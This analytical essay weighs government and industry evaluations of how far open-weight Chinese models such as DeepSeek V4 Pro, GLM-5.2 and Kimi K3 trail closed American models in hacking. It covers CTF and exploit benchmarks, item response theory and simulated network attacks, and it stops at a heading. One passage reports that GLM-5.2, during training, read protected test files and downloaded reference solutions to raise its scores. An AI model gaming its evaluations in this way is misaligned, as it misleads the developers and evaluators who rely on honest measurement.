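Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the September evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The hacking scores support his claim about DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the gap between the best American model and V3.1 was largest in hacking and software engineering, and far smaller on tests of knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, V3.1 scored 89.0% and Opus 4, the best American model,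 scored 90.2%.

Most of the hacking gap in these scores was between closed and open-weight models, not between American and Chinese ones. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 33.5 points higher than V3.1. It also scored 24 points higher than gpt-oss, which the same American company had released two days before GPT-5, so only 9.5 points separate gpt-oss from the Chinese model. On CVE-Bench, Opus 4 led V3.1 by 30 points and gpt-oss by 24.5, which leaves 5.5 points between the two open-weight models. CAISI's evaluation was also more cautious than Lutnick. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, CAISI wrote that its measurements had known methodological limitations and that including a model was not a claim that the model was superior.

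Eric Hartford, a developer who makes open-weight models without refusal training, called the evaluation a political "hit piece". Much of his criticism concerns privacy and security claims unrelated to hacking skill, but three of his objections in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* are relevant to this comparison: CAISI left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, left out older American models, and used private tests that nobody else can reproduce.

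The objection about open models is the weakest, because CAISI tested gpt-oss. Adding Llama would probably not have changed which open-weight model led. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Llama 4 Maverick solved 7 of the 40 Cybench tasks and gpt-oss solved 11.

Anyone can run Cybench, but CVE-Bench is private, so outsiders can't check whether the selection of tasks favours particular models. Private tasks do have an advantage, because models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI said that it had committed to its set of tests in advance and had not chosen them by their results. That addresses the concern about cherry-picking in the 2026 evaluation, but not necessarily in the 2025 one.

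Hartford wanted older American models included to compare how easily they could be misused. Their absence matters even more for measuring the lag, because without them the Chinese models' lags have no upper bound. CAISI could have supplied one, since its review of Cybench logs also covered o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025. If the best of these scored below 40%, its release date would put an upper limit on how far V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking trailed. If any of them scored 40% or more, both models' lags were longer than a comparison with Opus 4 suggests.

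## CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro and its eight-month estimate

On 1 May 2026, CAISI published an estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April, was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI's 2025 scores had set no upper limit on how far Chinese models trailed. The new estimate combines results in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so it describes a lag in general ability. The evaluation gives no separate lag for hacking.

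CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved and the overall rating CAISI calculated from the results.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (imputed) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 79% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 78% | 60% | 41% |
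| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | 79% | 63% | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 100% | 92% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 94% | 92% |
| All five | Overall rating | 800 ± 28 | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 |

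### The setup and the CTF scores

CAISI ran V4 on its own cloud servers, with DeepSeek's recommended settings and the longest reasoning mode. For tests in which a model acts over many steps, it used Inspect's standard agent, with the usual budget of 1 million weighted tokens for each CTF challenge. To check that its copy of V4 worked properly, CAISI repeated GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. V4 scored 90%, almost the same as the 90.1% in DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). This check would reveal a badly configured model, but it might miss a fault that appears only over a long series of commands.

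On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 solved about 200 of the 285 challenges and Opus 4.6 about 130. V4's score of 32% is equivalent to about 90 challenges. GPT-5.4 mini, which also scored 32%, is a small, cheap model that CAISI included to compare costs. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks compared, counting only tasks that both models solved.

V4 trailed closed models on CTFs by at least two months, because Opus 4.6 came out in February and scored higher. The scores set no upper bound on the lag, because the table has no older closed model with a lower CTF score. The best closed score in the table rose by 25 points between Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-5.5 in April, or 10 to 12 points a month. At that pace, a closed model would have reached V4's 32% a little over a month before Opus 4.6, so V4's lag would be roughly four months. The true lag is probably longer, because the improvement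 in April was unusually large.

### How item response theory rates a model

CAISI based its eight-month estimate on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed to analyse exams. A raw exam score depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions. IRT separates the two by estimating an ability for each student and a difficulty for each question. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions.

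In the version that CAISI uses, each model has one ability, written θ (theta), and each task has one difficulty, written δ (delta). The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

probability of success = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task if its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

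CAISI starts with only a large grid of results, with a row for each model and a column for each task. To estimate the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ), a computer typically begins with guesses, calculates how probable the actual successes and failures would be if those guesses were right, and adjusts the guesses until the actual results are as probable as possible. A task that only the best models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability.

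For example, a model that solves 8 of 10 tasks, all with a difficulty of 0, has a best-fitting ability of 1.39, because σ(1.39) is 80%. If the tasks all had a difficulty of 2 instead, its ability would be 3.39. IRT can therefore compare models that took different tests, as long as enough models took some of the same tests. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones that V4 did not take. It weighted each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain, so a benchmark with hundreds of tasks does not count for more than one with 30.

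CAISI then converts the abilities into points like the Elo ratings used in chess. Only differences between ratings have a meaning, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged. In its July 2026 report on another Chinese model, CAISI explains that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1.)

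GPT-5.5's published rating is 1260 and V4's is 800. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4's, since 10^(460 ÷ 400) is about 14. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and V4's are 1 to 14, so V4 solves it about 7% of the time. Allowing for the margins of error in both ratings, the ratio is probably between 11 and 18, and V4's success rate on that task is probably between 5% and 8%.

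If GPT-5.5's odds of solving each task are 14 times V4's, it will solve more tasks than V4, but fewer than 14 times as many. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which GPT-5.5 solves 93%, 50% and 7% of the time. Dividing the odds by 14 gives V4 success rates of about 50%, 7% and less than 1%. GPT-5.5 would average 50% and V4 about 19%. The gap between average scores depends on how many tasks are hard enough to challenge one model but not so hard that both fail.

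### How CAISI filled in V4's missing CTF results

V4 attempted only some of the 285 CTF challenges, so CAISI estimated the missing results with item response theory (IRT). IRT uses other models' results to estimate how difficult the remaining challenges are. It then combines those difficulties with V4's estimated ability to calculate V4's chance of solving each one, and the average of those chances fills in the missing part of the score.

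Suppose a model attempts the easier half of a test and solves 50% of those tasks. If the other half is 400 points harder, the model's odds of solving each task there are 1 to 10, or about 9%. Its imputed score for the whole test is about 30%, so reporting 50% would make the model look much better than it is.

Researchers often use IRT to reduce the number of tasks they need. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites work by Kipnis and colleagues, who cut six benchmarks from a total of 28,632 questions to less than 3% of that number. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) notes that its own IRT-based test needs far fewer evaluations but depends on additional assumptions.

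CAISI's evaluation does not report how many challenges V4 attempted, how CAISI chose them or why V4 did not attempt the rest. The selection matters more than the number. If V4 had attempted a random quarter of the challenges, the standard error of its score would be about 5.5 percentage points, twice the 2.7 points that CAISI later gave for GPT-5.5. Even then, chance could not explain the 39-point gap to GPT-5.5 and would be unlikely to explain the 14-point gap to Opus 4.6. But the formula corrects only for how hard the attempted challenges were, not for the kind of skill they required, so the imputed score would be too low if, for example, the sample contained an unusual number of cryptography puzzles and V4 was poor at cryptography.

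It is also unclear whether CAISI estimated the missing results from V4's hacking ability alone or from its overall ability. The second method would let V4's results in other domains affect its CTF score. The published figures are consistent with either method. GPT-5.4 mini, rated 749 overall, scored 32% on the CTF set, and Opus 4.6, rated 999, scored 46%. A straight line between those points gives 35% for a model rated 800, close to V4's 32%. The imputed score is therefore weaker evidence about V4's hacking skill than a complete run would be.

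### From a rating to eight months

CAISI converts V4's rating into months by plotting ratings against release dates and fitting a straight trend line to the best American models. The lag is the time between when that line reached V4's rating of 800 and when V4 was released.

CAISI fits another line to the best Chinese models. According to its July report, a model is part of its country's frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from that country, and the lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model with reasoning. The lines compare countries, but the leading American models are closed, so V4's gap also shows how far an open-weight model trailed closed ones.

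CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, so a direct comparison between models agrees with the trend line. If GPT-5's rating was also about 800, American models gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, the margin of error in V4's rating, 28 points either way, equals only about two weeks of progress. Most of the uncertainty in the eight-month estimate comes from the choice of tests and the assumptions behind the rating.

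CAISI's chart also shows the Chinese models falling further behind over time. Other general indexes give somewhat different results. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) notes that on Epoch AI's index, which uses a similar method with different benchmarks, open models have stayed roughly three to seven months behind since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. An index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

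None of these figures measures the lag on CTF tests specifically. Hacking makes up one fifth of CAISI's overall rating, and a model's lag in hacking could be much larger or smaller than its overall lag. For instance, UK AISI found that V4's performance on its narrow cyber tasks was comparable to that of a model only five months older.

### Where the assumptions may fail

CAISI chose this form of IRT because it is simple and predicts results well. Its main simplification is to give each model a single ability for everything from geometry to hacking, so a model with a higher rating should have a better chance on every task. But V4 scored one to five points higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience, though its rating is 199 points lower. Chance may explain some of those differences, but V4 also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the CTF set, PortBench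 and ARC-AGI-2, so the two models appear to have different strengths. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* makes a similar point about AI benchmarks in general, and tests a version of IRT that gives each model four abilities.

Each model gets a single overall ability rating, which combines its stronger and weaker subjects. If V4 is better at mathematics than at hacking, its rating of 800 overstates its hacking ability, and the gap in hacking could be longer than eight months. Similarly, the 7% in the GPT-5.5 example is a prediction for a typical task across the five domains, so V4's actual chance on a hacking task could be lower or higher.

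The formula also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. But a faulty task may defeat any model at random, and a task with a published solution may be easy for any model that has seen it. The formula gives a very weak model almost no chance on a hard question, even though the model can sometimes guess the right answer if the question is multiple-choice. This affects GPQA-Diamond but not the CTF set, where a model is very unlikely to guess the flag.

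The margins of error may be too narrow because the formula treats each result as independent once it has accounted for ability and difficulty. Several CTF challenges may depend on the same technique, and a model that does not know it will fail them all. The formula would then count one gap in the model's knowledge as several separate failures.

The small number of models may also weaken the estimate. An exam may have thousands of students and a few dozen questions, while AI benchmarks have far more tasks than models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting IRT models, using results simulated under 18,000 conditions based on six common benchmarks. Some of the methods that can handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and task difficulties when there were few AI models, or when the models' abilities did not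 follow a bell curve. CAISI had 35 models and has not said which fitting method it used, so it is hard to tell how far these problems affect its estimate. Its formula has few quantities to estimate, which should help. The large gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 is also much less likely to be an artefact than a small one, such as V4's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini.

Converting the gap into months assumes that American models improved at a steady rate. If their progress sped up, a straight line would be too high at some dates and too low at others, so the estimated lag would be off by different amounts for different models. The match with GPT-5 suggests that this error was small for V4.

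### What DeepSeek claimed

CAISI said that DeepSeek's own data, unlike CAISI's, showed V4 to be about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On the tests in *DeepSeek-V4*, V4 comes close to both. It beat Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 tests for which the report gives scores for both models, and trailed by less than two points on another 8.

DeepSeek's own report estimates that V4 trails the best models in reasoning by "approximately 3 to 6 months", placing it ahead of GPT-5.2 and slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, treats this as a concession broadly in line with estimates of a seven-month American lead. CAISI and DeepSeek therefore disagree over whether the gap is eight months or three to six, a much smaller difference than CAISI's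 contrast between eight months and two.

The difference is even smaller for work that resembles hacking. DeepSeek tested V4 as an agent on 30 programming tasks from its engineers' own work. V4 solved 67%, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Opus 4.5, which was five months older than V4. Opus 4.5 solved one more task than V4, so the two were effectively level.

DeepSeek's main comparison with closed models includes no CTF test, so it neither supports nor contradicts CAISI's hacking score. The only agent benchmark the two evaluations share is SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%. CAISI says that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and token budget. Its scores were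 lower for both models, but the difference was larger for V4, so CAISI found a gap of 5 points where DeepSeek found 0.2. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the test setup as well as the choice of benchmarks.

### Whether the result depends on secret benchmarks

Brand and Lambert attribute V4's low rating to three results. They cite the CTF score because CAISI extrapolated it from a subset, PortBench because it is private, and ARC-AGI-2 because CAISI scored it differently from the public leaderboards. These three tests do account for most of the difference. V4 led Opus 4.6 on four of the other six tests and was no more than five points behind on the remaining two.

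Only two of the three are secret, however. CAISI's held-out benchmarks, whose tasks developers should not have seen, are PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. In its July report, CAISI calls the CTF set public, and its challenges come from the open archive of more than 650 that Gupta and colleagues describe. Secrecy therefore can't explain V4's low CTF score, unless CAISI used V4's overall ability to fill in the missing results.

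The complaint applies more strongly to the eight-month estimate. With the five domains weighted equally, ARC-AGI-2 accounts for a fifth of the weight of V4's nine benchmarks and PortBench for a tenth, so held-out tests make up 30%. Their actual influence is probably greater, because strong models score close to the maximum on most of the other tests, which makes those tests poor at separating them. V4 scored 96% or 97% on each mathematics benchmark, so GPT-5.5 could score only a few points higher. Without the two held-out tests, V4's rating would probably be closer to that of Opus 4.6, and its estimated lag would be shorter, but the remaining tests would also be worse at detecting any real lag.

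PortBench's tasks are secret, like those of CVE-Bench, so outsiders can't check them, but developers are unlikely to have trained models on the answers. Outsiders can check the public CTF tasks, but all four models may have been trained on published solutions, since the archive's website, which Gupta and colleagues maintain, lists competitions going back to 2011. It is unclear which model benefited most.

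The different scoring of ARC-AGI-2 is a weaker objection, because CAISI scored every model the same way, by averaging across tasks. Its figures are therefore comparable with each other, though not with the public leaderboards. V4 scored 17 points below Opus 4.6.

CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have chosen tests because V4 did badly on them, although this doesn't show that the set was balanced. CAISI was more selective in the chart contrasting its findings with DeepSeek's. One half shows the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, and the other shows only the benchmarks from CAISI's set on which V4 lagged. The mathematics results, where V4 did well, appear in CAISI's full table.

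Brand and Lambert's other objection is that CAISI's standard agent is too simple. Developers now train models to work inside more elaborate software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and a basic loop with a fixed token budget may not show their full ability. This suggests CAISI's CTF scores could be too low for every model, but it does not show that a better agent would help V4 more than GPT-5.5. Lambert thinks the real performance gap between open and closed models is larger than Brand does.

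## GLM-5.2 in American and British tests

CAISI had only a partial CTF result for DeepSeek V4 Pro and gave no separate lag for hacking. It tested the next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, more fully. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, the same day AISI published its own study. The two institutes used different tasks and token budgets, but both found that GLM-5.2 performed much like Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released in February. AISI found this only on its shorter tasks; GLM-5.2 did worse in a long simulated attack.

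### CAISI's scores

CAISI used its 285 CTF challenges, CTF-Archive-Diamond, and ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. The CTF scores for Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from CAISI's May evaluation.

| Model | Weights | CTF-Archive-Diamond | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 70.5% ± 2.7 | 40.7% ± 1.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 65.6% ± 2.8 | 57.2% ± 1.1 |
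| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 48.4% ± 3.0 | 38.1% ± 1.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | Closed | 46% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 39.3% ± 2.9 | 21.4% ± 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 32% (imputed) | – |

GLM-5.2 solved 112 of the CTF challenges, while the leader, GPT-5.5, solved 201 and scored 31 points higher. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 trailed the leader, Mythos Preview, by 36 points. It trailed Opus 4.8 by 9 points on the CTF set and 17 on ExploitBench.

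The margins in the table are standard errors, and a 95% range is about twice as wide, so GLM-5.2's true solve rate on challenges like these could be anywhere from about 34% to 45%. The ExploitBench margins look too narrow. They are about the size that comes from running each of the 41 flaws three times and treating all 16 capabilities in every run as independent results. But the capabilities build on each other, so a model that gets stuck early on one flaw will miss several at once. Even if the true margins were four times as wide, chance would be unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's 17-point gap to Opus 4.8.

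CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to give its users that version. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test, so the compression probably did little harm to the model's performance.

### What the match with Opus 4.6 means

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as skilled at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was released a little over four months earlier. This judgement comes from a rating that uses item response theory to combine only hacking results, from the CTF set, ExploitBench, and the older Cybench and CVE-Bench tests.

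GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 less closely on CTF challenges alone. Opus 4.6 scored 46%, almost 7 points more than GLM-5.2, a difference of about 19 challenges. If the two models were equally good and their scores were unrelated, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. Both models attempted the same challenges, so the probability is probably lower.

The combined rating can still be right. On CAISI's scale, the difference between 46% and 39% is roughly 50 points if all the challenges are equally hard, and somewhat more if they are not. The margin of error on DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall rating was 28 points either way, and a rating based only on hacking tests uses fewer results. Two models could therefore have similar ratings even if one was slightly better at CTF challenges. GLM-5.2 may also have done relatively well on another of the tests, but CAISI's table of results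 omits Opus 4.6, so it does not show which one.

For CTF challenges alone, a lag of about five months is a better estimate. Closed models gained about 10 points a month between February and April. At that pace, a closed model would have reached GLM-5.2's score about three weeks before Opus 4.6 came out. The pace was unusually fast, so the true lag could be longer.

GLM-5.2 was further behind closed models in general ability than in hacking. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. One of its weakest results was 42% on PortBench, the private test of rewriting programs in another language. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on that test in May. Z.ai had rated the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, and published no hacking scores.

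GLM-5.2's low score on a private test may mean that it had seen solutions to some of the public ones, including the CTF set. Z.ai reported a related problem, according to Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026). During training, GLM-5.2 sometimes read protected test files or downloaded reference solutions to raise its score. It did so more often than its predecessor, and Z.ai built a safeguard against this. Closed models may also have learned public solutions in training, so the effect on the gap is unclear.

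### AISI's 70 separate tasks

AISI's results provide a check because they come from another set of tasks. Its narrow cyber tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering, attacks on websites, and cryptography. The four difficulty levels correspond to human experience:

| Level | Who could typically solve the tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
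| Apprentice | Someone with about 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

Each model made five attempts at every task, under AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels. Those two models came out four months before GLM-5.2 and were the best closed models for hacking at the time. Because GLM-5.2 matched models from two companies, the result is less likely to depend on the particular strengths of Opus 4.6.

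AISI had found that newer models gain the most from higher token limits, so a limit of 2.5 million tokens might hold back a strong closed model more than a weaker open one and hide a gap between them. AISI therefore repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and all 96 tasks in the suite. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each matched the same closed models as before.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, though the match appears looser than GLM-5.2's. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter about AI research, reads AISI's chart as placing V4 between Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025), which would put V4's lag between five and about eight months. CAISI's general rating also placed V4 close to GPT-5, so the two institutes may disagree less about V4 than their figures of five and eight months suggest.

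AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it probably slightly underestimated their full ability. Better-adapted software could therefore shorten the lags, though similar tuning might also help closed models.

### A long attack on a simulated company

"The Last Ones" is AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company. The model starts with a foothold inside a network divided into four parts. To get to the protected database, it has to map the machines it can reach, exploit their weaknesses, steal passwords and other credentials, and use these to move to further machines. It also has to reverse-engineer software.

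*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the original setup as a standard agent with the hacking tools of Kali Linux. The 100-million-token budget is far more than a model can read at once, so the software around the model condenses the record of earlier work as the attack goes on. AISI reports the average number of steps completed, usually over ten attempts, so a model gets credit for progress even if it never reaches the database.

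| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on narrow tasks | Lag | Result on "The Last Ones" | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | As far as Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11, about a third of the way through. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. AISI's result puts no upper limit on how far V4 lags in this test. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but to V4 only on the narrow tasks.

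A long attack can magnify small differences in reliability. If one model completes each step 98% of the time and another 95%, and any failure ends the attack, they would be 3 points apart on a one-step task. Over 32 steps, the first would complete 52% of its attacks and the second 19%. Models in AISI's tests can retry a failed step, so the real effect is probably smaller, but a slightly less reliable model will still tend to fall further behind as the attack gets longer.

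AISI treats the result as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks for two reasons. It has only a few cyber ranges, although results on the others were broadly similar. The point where GLM-5.2 stalled also doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

A separate test points towards the second explanation. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the security company Irregular reports results from three test suites that it ran on its own copy of the model. GLM-5.2 did best on the self-contained tasks, where it wrote its own exploits and changed its approach when the first attempt failed. It solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, a suite of multi-stage attacks, where it often mapped the target or completed an early break-in but failed to carry that progress through the remaining stages. It also solved nothing in the third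 suite, which tested open-ended research on real software.

Irregular placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overall, but found it less reliable, and all three closed models did better on the multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2's techniques were about as sophisticated as theirs, so Irregular concluded that the model's main weakness was sustaining a long attack. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and so not a neutral observer, makes the broader claim that open-weight models can look strong on separate tasks yet generalise less well than closed ones. The results fit that claim, but a difference in how the companies trained their models for long tasks would explain them equally well.

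### Whether the gap narrowed after 2025

AISI says the gap was 4 to 7 months in 2026, smaller than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. The improvement is clear on narrow tasks, where the two newer models trailed by four and five months. It is much less clear on long attacks, because GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months is within the 2025 range and V4's lag was longer. AISI has not published the 2025 results for individual models, and the 2026 figure covers only two models.

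The lag could also have shortened only because closed models were improving faster, with the gap in skill unchanged. AISI first estimated that the length of task the best models can complete was doubling every eight months in 2025. At that pace, a lag of 6 to 10 months was 0.75 to 1.25 doublings. At the newer pace of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 or 5 months is 0.85 to 1.06 doublings, which is about the same gap. But AISI's newer estimate covers the whole period since late 2024. If 4.7 months was already the right figure in 2025, open-weight models were then 1.3 to 2.1 doublings behind, and the gap in skill has since narrowed.

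Neither calculation includes the large improvement in closed models in April 2026. By May, GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed a range called "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after those models and did not match either of them, so open-weight models were already taking more than two months to catch up. As AISI warned, its lags do not predict when they will.

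### The claim that GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos

Press coverage in June gave a very different impression. The Wall Street Journal reported on 26 June that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs, according to *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026). A day earlier, Axios had said in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent, citing tests by the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry.

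Semgrep tested only one kind of flaw, the insecure direct object reference. A website has this flaw if, for example, a logged-in user can change the account number in a web address to someone else's and read that person's data. Semgrep gave each model the code of real applications, a description of the flaw and a strategy for finding it. It scored the models with F1, a measure that combines the share of reported flaws that are real with the share of real flaws the model finds.

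GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer Opus models, and GPT-5.5 scored 20%. Semgrep did not test Mythos, which its title mentions as a joke, and cautioned that the results came from "one task, one dataset, one run".

The results are a poor measure of general hacking skill. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on CAISI's CTF set but scored lower on this test than three open-weight models. When Semgrep ran GPT-5.5 inside its own product, which lists the places in the code worth checking, the model's score rose from 20% to 61%. That 41-point gain from the surrounding software is far larger than the two-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6.

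GLM-5.2's lead also disappeared in a follow-up. For Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), the company scanned its hardest application five times with each model. GLM-5.2 found an average of 14% of the 27 known flaws per scan, the same as Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5 found 15%. Across all five scans, GLM-5.2 found about six different flaws and the two closed models about four each, but its findings varied more between scans. All the models missed the same 19 flaws. GLM-5.2 was competitive, but the task was too hard to show much difference between the models.

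Graphistry tested defensive work, using 59 CTF tasks about investigating security incidents. GLM-5.2 solved 28, the most of any open-weight model and as many as some closed ones, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026). Claude Opus solved 35 when run within Graphistry's own software. eWeek concluded that the two companies' tests support a narrow claim about assisted security analysis and do not show that GLM-5.2 equals Mythos at writing exploits or finding unknown flaws by itself.

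Outsiders had little chance in June to check the claim that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, repeated the claim but noted that researchers could not always get access to Mythos. Anthropic had limited it to selected organisations, and a US government order then shut off its successor, Mythos 5, for about two weeks. By late May, the selected organisations had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, a much broader search than Semgrep's test, which covered one familiar type of flaw.

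CAISI did have access to Mythos Preview, and its results contradict any general claim that GLM-5.2 is equal to it. Mythos Preview led GLM-5.2 by 26 points on the CTF set and scored more than two and a half times as high on ExploitBench. These tests measure whether a model can exploit a weakness, and ExploitBench provides the flaw's location. GLM-5.2 could therefore still match Mythos at spotting certain simple bugs in code, but nobody had shown that it did.

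SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, was more cautious than the June headlines. It found GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on Opus 4.7 because the model refused so many tasks, so the hacking comparison depends mainly on GPT-5.5, which was less than two months old when GLM-5.2 came out. If GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model from two or three months before GPT-5.5, its release-date lag would be four or five months, about the same as on AISI's narrow tasks.

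## Kimi K3 in the joint assessment of July 2026

GLM-5.2 led open-weight models in hacking for only a month. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot, the Beijing company behind Kimi K2 Thinking, released Kimi K3 on its own service and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their results on 23 July, before the weights were out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers ExploitBench and the simulated company attack "The Last Ones", neither of which is a CTF test.

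| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | Flaws exploited to run any code | Average step reached on "The Last Ones" (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models (average) | Closed | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 |

Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests but trailed the American models by a wide margin. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 demonstrated an average of about 5 of the 16 capabilities per flaw, compared with about 4 for GLM-5.2 and about 12 for the American models. The most powerful capability is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 didn't achieve it on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models did on almost half. This doesn't prove that Kimi K3 can't do it, because a model that could fully exploit 7% of such flaws would still fail on all 41 about one time in twenty.

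Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name those American models. They were probably newer than the ones CAISI had compared with GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, when Mythos Preview led with 57.2%. Its successor, Mythos 5, scored 78.0%, according to Z.ai figures reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The best open-weight score had risen since CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, but the gap to the leaders had grown from 36 points to 44 because the closed models in the comparison had improved more.

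### Why there is no CTF score

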